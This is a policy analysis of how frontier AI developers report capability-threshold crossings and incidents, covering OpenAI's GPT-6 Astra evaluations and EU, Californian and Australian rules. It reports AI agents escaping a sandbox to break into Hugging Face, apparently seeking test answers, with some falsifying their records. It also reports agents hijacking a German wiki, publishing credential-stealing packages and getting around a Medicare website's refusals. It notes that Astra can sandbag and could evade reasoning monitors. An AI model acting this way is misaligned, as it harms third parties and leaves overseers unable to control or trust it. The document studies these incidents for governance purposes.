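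Politics may also have mattered. Earlier in the year, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government put the company on a national security blacklist. OpenAI had an easier time. It delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, still complained about "the government picking the customers".

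The best reply to companies' fear is that much of the unpredictability arose because there was no procedure. In June, Amazon's finding went from a chief executive to the Treasury Secretary, and Commerce issued its order the next day. Under O'Brien and colleagues' clearing-house scheme, the finding would have gone through a coordinator, whose technical partners could have checked whether weaker models did the same thing.

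But a duty to notify would not by itself have stopped Commerce from using its export-control powers. For that, the law would also have to say what evidence officials need before they intervene and how a company can challenge them. Anthropic and OpenAI both pressed the administration to write down a process for reviewing new models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic has also begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Its proposal would score four things:

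- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how easily someone could turn it into an attack;
- how easily others could find it.

Kessler told the House hearing that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, he replied that companies now knew Commerce had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the president's voluntary review process. A company that fears arbitrary government action therefore takes a risk whether it comes forward or stays silent.

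Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. DW reported, citing a letter seen by Reuters, that Commerce did so on the condition that Anthropic look for and deal with security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report any malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. After the dispute, Anthropic had a reporting obligation under a letter addressed to it alone, whereas a statute would have bound its competitors too.

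### How positions have moved

The survey took place almost two years before these events, and the two best-known frontier developers now ask for regulation they might have resisted then. On 12 June, the day it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all its customers, Anthropic accepted in a statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The company's draft bill, the AEGIS Act, is based on its Advanced AI Framework from the same month.

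In its June blueprint, OpenAI proposed mandatory federal evaluation of the most capable models before release but argued that regulators should not decide whether companies could deploy them, according to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026). It also called for yearly independent audits and mandatory reports of critical incidents involving deployed models. In August, the company asked California to add to SB 53, the state's 2025 frontier AI transparency law.

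OpenAI went further on 9 September, when its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). The proposal includes common testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reporting. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* adds "pre-deployment evaluation gates" to the list. It is unclear from the proposal whether a model that failed at such a gate could still go on sale. If it could not, OpenAI would have dropped its June objection to regulators deciding on deployment. The proposal does not endorse a particular federal bill, and Congress would still have to settle the capability thresholds and the evaluators' powers, as Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para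 la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) points out.

OpenAI backed four California bills on the same day, none of which would require a developer to tell the state about a dangerous capability. It said that it had previously declined to endorse some of them and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. Two of the bills, which the governor signed that day, set up systems for approving outside evaluators and registering AI auditors. Diario TI notes that the first of these does not require developers to hire an evaluator. The third bill is about child safety in companion chatbots, and the fourth would require makers of synthetic DNA to screen orders.

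A company can support incident reporting without supporting the reporting of threshold crossings. OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which would exclude most early warning signs from mandatory reporting. OpenAI's September position is compatible with that. If someone repeated the 2024 survey today, OpenAI's staff might well give high scores to regulation and incident reporting but still hesitate over notifying an independent body about a test result.

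Other parts of the industry have different interests. Small software firms mostly want exemptions. Companies that rely on frontier models for cyber defence want uninterrupted access to them, which is partly why security executives objected to the June order. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models and has invested in the company, yet its chief executive raised concerns about Fable 5 with the government.

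### Rules that companies can shape

Critics suspect that developers ask for regulation to get rules that suit them. Fortune (2026) reported this criticism of OpenAI's request to California. An expert accepted that the company may partly want to prevent a catastrophe, but the request also raised suspicion of a "regulatory moat", meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors.

When regulation shields large companies from competition, it usually does so by imposing costs that only they can afford. The current proposals mostly avoid this. OpenAI wants the requirements to apply to a small group of well-funded developers and not to start-ups or researchers. Anthropic's framework would exempt small firms by setting minimum levels of revenue or research spending.

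Large developers could benefit in less obvious ways. They can help design the tests that decide when a duty applies, and ask for a federal law that overrides stricter state ones. A company also gains an advantage over rivals of its own size if the law requires what the company already does. These advantages give legislators good reason to check the details of a company's proposal, but they do not make the proposal wrong. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thezvi thought OpenAI's June document understated the problem but was still much better than expected.

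OpenAI's conduct in 2026 gives the critics a stronger argument. When the company called for incident-reporting rules in September, Reuters had just reported that its agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites to communicate without permission. In the spring, some of the agents had taken over a German website and used it as a message board for other agents. OpenAI officials may sincerely have wanted a law requiring everyone to report such incidents, but they had known about the German case for weeks without voluntarily disclosing it.

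## Whether anyone can say when a threshold has been crossed

Developers infer that a model has crossed a capability threshold from test scores, expert opinion and sometimes experiments with people. Nobody observes the crossing directly, whereas a hijacked website, like the German one that OpenAI's agents took over, leaves evidence that an investigator can check. Company officers decide whether the evidence of a crossing is strong enough, so a duty to report crossings can only be as clear as their decision.

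OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) documents in some detail the company's decision about which capability thresholds the model had crossed. OpenAI rated the model Critical for cyberattacks, High for biological and chemical threats, and below High for the ability to improve AI systems.

### How developers reach a finding

Automated tests are the quickest way to collect evidence. OpenAI uses four to judge whether a model has High capability in biology, which means it could meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. Each test has an indicative threshold, or warning level, based on how well human experts do.

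| Test | Warning level | Astra's raw score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on lab knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers because it trains its models to refuse dangerous questions, and a model that refuses may know the answer. On that basis, Astra exceeded the warning level on three of the four tests. On raw scores it exceeded only two, because it passed the level for hands-on knowledge only when refusals counted as correct. OpenAI also suspects that two of those three tests are saturated, meaning that models now score too well for the results to reveal much, and it may retire both. Astra would then be above the warning level on one of the remaining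 tests and below it on the other.

The warning levels are uncertain too. The one for unpublished protocols is the 80th percentile score among 12 scientists, roughly the third-best score. One or two unusually strong recruits could have raised it noticeably.

A model can also get a high score from memory. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. In response, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two zero-days, flaws that the software's makers did not know about.

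Low scores are no more conclusive. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound, since better prompting, more time or extra tools might bring out abilities its testers missed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also warns that Astra can deliberately underperform in tests without its monitors noticing, at least when testers push it to do so.

Expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe a model for dangerous behaviour, comes closer to real conditions. For Astra's cyber assessment, OpenAI's specialists gave the model a goal, the software's source code and some standard tools, then supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser. The specialists then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, which a grader that checked only whether the attack worked would have missed. They asked Astra to adapt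 the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

When a threshold is defined by how much a model helps novices, the most direct evidence is a trial that compares people who have the model with people who don't. Multiple-choice questions measure whether the model answers correctly, but someone who receives a correct answer may still fail at the laboratory bench. Trials with people take much longer than automated tests, though, and the company may have a newer model before a trial finishes. OpenAI considered earlier laboratory trials when it rated Astra, and says further trials might change the biology rating.

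Company officers then have to weigh all this. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leaders. With Astra, the leaders decided the safeguards were good enough for a public launch.

### Twenty-seven days or two

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical cyber level if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" (hardened means strengthened against attack) without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

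On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It had come to that conclusion the night before, after a few days of results. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold. The rollout began two days later.

An outsider could have disputed the second announcement. OpenAI's specialists had succeeded against a browser and an operating system, and whether two targets count as "many" is open to argument. In tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. An evaluator with only those results could reasonably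 have concluded that Astra was still below Critical. The two sets of results are compatible, because the targets differed and OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 subordinate agents, but two competent testers could have reached different findings in the same week.

A duty to notify would have started 27 days before the rollout if it began when OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level, and two days before if it began when OpenAI found that Astra had reached that level. With seven days to report, as in Moran's bill, OpenAI could have waited until 14 August in the first case and until 8 September in the second, five days after the rollout began.

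Under Moran's bill, which uses neither test, the notification period starts when a company reasonably believes that its model has the capability. A company that cannot rule out a capability doesn't necessarily believe that, so OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that no notice was due in August.

By 7 August, OpenAI had voluntarily told the US administration that it planned to delay the release, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It is unclear from the quotation whether officials also received test results. Everyone else learned of the suspicion from the announcement, which contained no scores. OpenAI published its first figures on 1 September.

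Sam Altman confirmed in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) that the administration also reviewed the model before release. The review was voluntary and took place under a framework that can give officials access for up to 30 days. The White House does not plan to publish the framework. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*, which relays the same interview, gives no date for the review. If the review had taken the full 30 days before the rollout, it would have begun on 4 August, before OpenAI had concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level.

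The UK's AISI also tested Astra, and its results appear in the system card of 3 September. It examined whether people could monitor the model by reading its reasoning, and found abilities that could help Astra evade such monitoring. It had limited time and could not complete its tests of the model on multi-step tasks. The card does not give the date of AISI's access. In its announcements of August and 1 September, OpenAI promised to work with "relevant government agencies" but named no public body, so the announcements do not show that it told the EU AI Office or the FTC directly.

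### Precaution without a later finding

OpenAI confirmed its suspicion about Astra's cyber abilities after 25 days, but its suspicion about biology has lasted much longer. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that could carry out tasks on the web for its users, and gave it a High rating for biology. This was a precautionary determination, in which the developer treats a threshold as crossed because it cannot rule that out. More than thirteen months later, OpenAI gave Astra a High rating for biology on the same basis.

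If the law required notification only when a developer found that a model had reached a threshold, it would have let OpenAI release both models without reporting either rating. OpenAI had strong safeguards in place for the danger, but it had not found that either model had reached the threshold.

In September 2026, by contrast, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1, its level for help with known chemical or biological weapons, but not CB-2, its level for novel ones. OpenAI's High and Critical levels for biology similarly distinguish known from novel threats. Under a "reached" rule, Anthropic would have had to report Opus 5.5 because it was more willing to state a firm conclusion, while OpenAI could have stayed silent about Astra, even if the two models gave novices the same amount of help.

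A rule would also have to specify whether developers must report every new model above a threshold or only their first. Requiring only the first would reduce the number of reports, but officials would not be told if a later model exceeded the threshold by much more.

### One model with three estimates

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates the length of tasks a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In June 2026, its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated.

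There is a reason for each way of scoring. Counting a cheated task as a failure lowers the estimate, although the model might have been able to do the task honestly, and counting it as a success raises the estimate when the model may have shown only that it can cheat. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If a law set a threshold at 40 hours, roughly a working week, the model would be below it on one estimate and well above it on the other two.

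Someone has to decide what the threshold is for and choose the scoring to match, because running the test more often would not settle which figure to use. For cyberattacks, some kinds of cheating are evidence of the dangerous ability. ExploitGym, another test in Astra's system card, gives credit only when a model breaks in through the intended flaw. That makes sense for measuring skill at a set task, but a hospital whose records were stolen would be harmed whichever flaw the attacker used.

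### Comparing the triggers

A law could require a report when a developer finds that a model has reached a threshold, when the developer cannot rule that out, or when a test score comes within a set margin of the warning level. It could also require reports on fixed dates, regardless of test results.

| Trigger | False alarms | Missed or late crossings | Incentive not to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold reached | Few | Many, especially where proof needs slow trials | Strong |
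| Cannot rule it out | More | Fewer | Weak if an untested model counts as not ruled out; otherwise strong |
| Score within a margin | Many where tests are nearly saturated | Dangers that the tests do not measure | Moderate, and developers may also prefer harder tests |
| Fixed dates | None, since the report need not claim a crossing | Those that arise between dates | Weak if the law specifies the tests |

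An invented example shows the trade-off between the first two. Suppose developers test 100 models, ten of which have crossed a threshold. Under a "reached" rule, they might report six of those ten and one of the other 90. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, they might report nine of the ten and 27 of the others. With the second rule, officials would read 36 reports instead of seven, and would miss one model that had crossed instead of four. The clearing house that O'Brien and colleagues designed could easily handle 26 extra false alarms. Nobody knows the real rates, because nobody has an independent way to establish which models have crossed.

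The incentives matter as much as the error rates. Under a "reached" rule, a company can avoid reporting by never finishing its trial. A "cannot rule out" rule can reverse this incentive, because a company that has done no serious testing cannot rule out the danger. But the law would have to state explicitly that the duty to notify applies in that case. If the duty began only when a company chose to announce its doubts, the company could avoid notifying anyone by running one easy test and declaring the danger ruled out.

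A margin requires no judgement on the day, but it can produce repeated warnings about the same level of capability. In one of the tests OpenAI uses for the Critical level in biology, a model predicts how well altered versions of a virus shell will package. The warning level is 0.6. Astra scored 0.528, which is 88% of that level, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529. If the law required a report at 80% of the warning level, both scores would trigger one, and officials would receive practically the same warning twice, with no sign of progress between the two models. On two of the other tests for the Critical level, Astra's best scores were 67% and 60% of the warning levels, so neither would trigger a report.

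Those warning levels are not firm either. OpenAI calls the 0.6 level preliminary, and it set the levels for its three newest tests partly by surveying 14 outside experts. A developer that wanted to make fewer reports could choose higher levels and probably find some experts to support them.

Fixed dates avoid the argument about whether a model has crossed a threshold. The voluntary review under the June 2026 executive order works roughly this way, since it depends on a planned release rather than a finding about the model's capabilities. But a date tied to release misses models that the developer keeps for its own use, and a calendar date can come too late. For example, a quarterly report due on 30 September would have reached officials 27 days after Astra's rollout began.

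Combining fixed dates with a "cannot rule out" rule would cover most of these gaps. The dates would force developers to run the tests, and the rule would prompt earlier notification of anything alarming found between dates.

### Two conclusions from weak measurement

One argument from this uncertainty is that a legal duty would be premature. If competent testers can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, it is hard to justify heavy daily fines for failing to report it. Companies would have their lawyers draft the findings, and few lawyers would let a client write "we cannot rule out" if those words triggered a legal deadline. Legislators might also write tests into law that become obsolete within a year. Respondents to the 2024 survey thought that the limits of evaluations made capability thresholds hard to set. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed its suspicion about Astra without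 waiting for certainty.

This is a good argument against attaching severe consequences to a finding that a threshold has been crossed. It is a less convincing reason to wait for better tests before requiring any reports, because tests keep becoming obsolete as AI improves. OpenAI first treated a released model as High for cyberattacks in February 2026. By September it had retired the tests it used to assess that level because they were saturated.

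The other response is that reports should start earlier and include the evidence, so that the recipient can form its own view. OpenAI's behaviour supports this. Based on its preliminary results, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also extended its monitoring to every use of the model with tools, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and on 18 August a significant number of projects were still on hold. Evidence that justifies this much disruption inside a company surely also justifies a short confidential report.

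Officials would need more than a list of scores from such a report. They would want to know how the company had treated refusals, which tests it considered saturated, how much time and computing power the model had, and whether any outside tester had reached a different result. For Astra, a first report in early August could have contained the preliminary results and the specialists' initial opinions. A supplement could have added the attack on the official browser and the fact that Irregular had not seen a fully hardened target compromised.

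This kind of duty also makes penalties easier to design. The law could punish a company for withholding test results or failing to run required tests. A company that sent accurate results but wrongly concluded that its model was below the Critical threshold would still have complied.

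## What developers report now, with and without a legal duty

EU rules come closest to requiring developers to send test results to officials. A developer that has signed the EU's code of practice must give regulators its results before it puts a model on the European market. For models that a company doesn't release, officials rely mostly on the company to share results voluntarily.

### What the EU requires

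In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required developers of general-purpose AI to report incidents, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Under Articles 51 and 52 of the EU's AI Act, developers must also notify the Commission within two weeks once a model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if the model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

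The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the test is how a model compares with its rivals, not whether it could help someone cause harm. In the invented pathogen case, the developer's training compute would already have triggered this notice, and Article 52 would not require another on day 24, when the company's committee finds that the model gives novices substantial help. A smaller model could acquire the same ability without triggering any notice.

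Article 55 covers what happens later. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, and must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" any serious incidents, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
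- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 55 does not require a developer to report a worrying test result, even one showing that a model has crossed a threshold. It does make testing compulsory, which reduces the risk that companies will avoid a reporting duty by not testing.

Companies can choose whether to sign the Code of Practice, and signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Before putting a model on the EU market, a signatory must send the AI Office a Model Report with its evaluation results and its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The results should reflect the model's full abilities, without refusals caused by its safeguards. Signatories must also define tiers of risk, mainly in terms of what a model can do, and a company would find it hard to justify a release without discussing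 the tiers its model had reached.

In the pathogen case, the AI Office would therefore learn of the committee's finding by day 30, the planned release date. That might be six days after the finding or on the morning of the launch. If the model's abilities grew after release, for example through further training, the developer would have to update its report once its original reasons no longer held. Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that near misses can also require an update, although the Act never mentions them.

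The code's deadlines for incidents are stricter. They run from when the developer becomes aware of the incident and depend on its severity. Developers have two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. After the first report, signatories must send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the Future of Life Institute. The reports must cover the chain of events, the model's part in them and the root cause.

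The EU regime is weakest for models that never go on sale, because a company that uses a dangerous model only for its own research never has to submit a Model Report. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in METR's guide to frontier AI regulations, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Lawyers disagree about how far that exclusion goes, and the Hugging Face break-in has made the question important.

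### Three state laws with one definition

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois' SB 315 define the term identically (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The definition has the same four categories as the federal FRONTIER Act, but three of them require harm, compared with one in the federal bill. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model count only if they lead to death or injury. The category for catastrophic risk requires mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. If a foreign government stole the weights of a model that had crossed a biological threshold, the developer might therefore not have to report the theft until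 somebody was hurt.

The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer, outside a test designed to elicit deception, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An alarming score on a pathogen test that went as planned would not qualify.

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, according to the statute text reproduced by Counsel Stack. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's limit will be 72 hours. California requires reports to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and a "short and plain" description.

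Two other requirements in SB 53 come closer to covering threshold crossings. Large developers must publish information about their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, so the public might learn of a crossing on release day. Normally every three months, they must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

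The summary covers unreleased models, but it concerns the risk from using them internally rather than their capabilities. In the pathogen case, the developer could reasonably assess that risk as low because its own staff were not trying to make weapons. Its summary might then omit the finding that outsiders with no training could get substantial help from the model. *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*, from the Institute for Law & AI, also points out that developers have to submit only the assessments they choose to make, so a developer that investigates less carefully has less to report to the state.

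CNA reported in September 2026 that US developers had no general duty to disclose dangerous behaviour or "alarming new capabilities" before these caused concrete harm. Federal rules require publicly listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. This requirement could apply to OpenAI and Anthropic if they go public, but it would not cover a capability discovered in a test, because that is not a cybersecurity incident.

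The table compares the present duties for a model that has crossed its developer's own threshold without causing any harm.

| Duty | Recipient | When | Would it cover the crossing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 52 notice | European Commission | Within two weeks of meeting the condition | Only by coincidence, since compute usually triggers the notice first |
| AI Act, Article 55 incident report | AI Office | Without undue delay | No |
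| EU code, Model Report | AI Office | Before release | Yes, if a signatory puts the model on the EU market |
| SB 53, incident report | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | No |
| SB 53, internal-use summary | California's Office of Emergency Services | Normally every three months | Only if the developer treats it as a risk from internal use |
| SB 53, published assessments | The public | At release | Probably, in outline |
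| RAISE Act and SB 315, incident reports | State authorities | 72 hours in New York | No |

### What companies have promised

Voluntary promises could cover the unreleased models that these laws mostly miss. The broadest set is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and to explain publicly how they were meeting the commitments. They also agreed to share details too sensitive to publish with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate".

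This assumes that governments should sometimes know more than the public. But the commitments set no deadline and do not require a company to share anything when its model crosses a threshold. A company could meet them by briefing officials once a year on its methods.

Some companies' own safety frameworks have been more specific. In 2025 Anthropic's policy included the promise, mentioned earlier, to tell the US government if a model needed stronger protections than ASL-2. Of the voluntary promises, this came closest to notifying a public body that a threshold had been crossed, because it applied when the company decided that a model needed more protection, whether or not that protection was already in place.

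Google DeepMind's 2025 pledge to inform government authorities was narrower, because it applied only if a model reached one of the company's thresholds and posed an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. A developer with good safeguards could conclude that it had mitigated the risk and didn't have to inform the authorities.

On day 24 of the pathogen case, a developer that had made Anthropic's promise would have to notify the US government, though with no fixed deadline. A developer that had adopted Google DeepMind's wording and had strong safeguards would probably not have to give notice. The companies wrote these policies themselves and can revise them.

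California's SB 53 has made such promises somewhat firmer by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. CalMatters (2025) reported that fines for violating a framework can reach $1 million. If a company promises in its framework to notify a government when a model has crossed a capability threshold, it may therefore break state law by staying silent. But this also gives companies a reason to leave the promise out, since they can be fined only if they have made it. A legislature that wanted to use this mechanism would have to require every framework to include a notification promise.

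OpenAI promised a new disclosure framework in September 2026, after outside researchers discovered that its agents had taken over the German wiki. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the company wanted to address misaligned behaviour that causes neither a security incident nor measurable harm. Misaligned behaviour means a model doing something its developer did not intend. A model can cross a capability threshold while doing exactly what its testers ask, so a disclosure policy focused on misbehaviour could omit such crossings.

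President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. An auditor might notice that a company had ignored its own finding that a model crossed a capability threshold. But neither an auditor nor a board committee is a public body, and the reported terms do not include a promise to notify one.

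### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face break-in?

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 tested the present arrangements. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the filters that block dangerous requests and confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment meant to have no internet access. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test.

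Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its agents were responsible. OpenAI also informed the AI Office. It was required to do so only if the event counts as a serious incident and the Act covers the models involved.

On the first point, the Act's wording favours OpenAI. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, find only one of the four kinds of harm plausible, "serious harm to property". In this part of the Act, "property" seems to mean physical objects, and the agents did not damage any. The definition fits badly because legislators wrote it for AI systems with a particular purpose, such as software that screens job applicants, and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models.

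The Commission reads the term more broadly. Its guidelines include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, such as cyberattacks and the copying of model weights out of a secure environment. The code, which OpenAI signed, also requires a report when a model's involvement leads directly or indirectly to such a breach. The guidelines also mention "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights, so the Commission evidently had in mind attacks by models as well as attacks on them.

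Neither document binds a court. Bastians and Herbosch still find the Commission's reading persuasive, because the reporting duty exists to inform regulators about systemic risks, and the code lists cyberattacks by a model among those risks. They also think the breach was serious. About 1,200 agents were involved, roughly 700 of them joined the attack, and some falsified the records of what they had done.

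It is harder to say whether the Act covered the models, because the main attacker was an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Küsters notes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model reaches the market and that the incident-reporting duty is tied to market access. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* identifies the same gap. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a good argument that it had no duty to report the incident to the EU.

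The internal model acted alongside GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released publicly on 9 July, while the incident was under way but before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. Because indirect involvement is enough, Bastians and Herbosch consider Sol the most natural basis for a duty to report. They add that a report triggered by Sol would also have had to describe the internal model, since leaving out the main attacker would omit "relevant information" that Article 55 requires.

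OpenAI was probably required to file the report if the Commission's reading is right. A court that stuck closely to the Act's wording could easily disagree, and the argument depends on a product launch that happened to fall in the same week. A company planning similar tests could greatly weaken the case for reporting by using only unreleased models.

California officials, however, said that the break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Because nobody was hurt, the incident could qualify only under the law's category for deception. Arnold and Llerena thought that the agents might have deceived OpenAI, and that the test was not designed to elicit that behaviour. But they doubted that the incident demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe, because the damage fell far short of the mass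 injury or billion-dollar losses in the statute. They also pointed out that officials might need a report to judge whether an incident meets these conditions, yet the law requires a report only if it does.

It is also unclear whether SB 53 covered the internal model. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that public data are not enough to determine whether this model exceeded that threshold.

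OpenAI's other reporting decisions did not obviously depend on how serious the incidents were. It reported the incident on the German wiki, a mostly abandoned website, to the Commission, although Hennis could not match it to any of the Act's four harms. But OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a library of code for programmers, with hundreds of packages. Some packages tried to steal users' credentials, so this incident looks more like a cybersecurity breach than the wiki incident does.

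Publicity may explain the difference. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that outside researchers found the wiki, not OpenAI or the AI Office. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said when the company's report arrived, so it is hard to judge how prompt it was. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI became more willing to report over the summer. The code encourages reporting by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Still, a regulator that relies on such filings cannot assume that it hears about the most serious events.

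### The Australian case

In the second test, OpenAI had no specific legal duty to report. An internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. The site had refused the agent's requests, and the agent found a way around the refusals. It read internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

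Documents that the Australian government gave to parliament in November show when most of what followed happened. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) and are in Australian eastern time. Officials have also dated the break-in to 18 June, which was still the date in the United States.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the website |
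| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally by this date |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September | Services Australia's cybersecurity team sees the email |
| 15 September | The team confirms the vulnerability |
| 19 September | Word has reached the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity and AI safety bodies |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice what its agent had done and then at least another 29 to tell the agency. The first delay is easier to excuse because the company found the break-in while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, a review it had begun after the Hugging Face incident. But by 12 August it knew whose website the agent had entered. If the EU code's five-day limit for serious breaches had applied from then, the report would have been due by 17 August.

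Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. His deputy, Richard Marles, described the impact as relatively minor. Both can be right, because the agency could not know the impact was minor until someone told it to investigate.

The government was slow too. OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and nobody at Services Australia noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. A law that set a deadline for OpenAI but let the company choose where to send the notice would have dealt with only part of the delay.

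The government ordered a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations. It published the recommendations on 10 November, but not the findings behind them. Recommendation 3 says the government should consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which could cover, for example, misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Despite that headline, the recommendation does not create a reporting duty or set a starting date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) makes clear.

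The review also recommended exploring legal protection for those who report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. According to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which cites the *Guardian*, another recommendation raises the possibility of a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm. Lawmakers would have to fit the two together carefully, because a developer that might face prosecution over an incident will want to know whether prosecutors can use its own report.

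The government went further in a separate announcement the same day, saying it would legislate safety requirements for frontier AI companies and propose a new regulator to enforce them, with technical help from the AI Safety Institute. Companies would have to rapidly notify the government of incidents, manage serious risks and allow independent evaluation of their models. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the announcement did not define which companies or models the rules would cover, or address limits on how officials could use the information in incident reports. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

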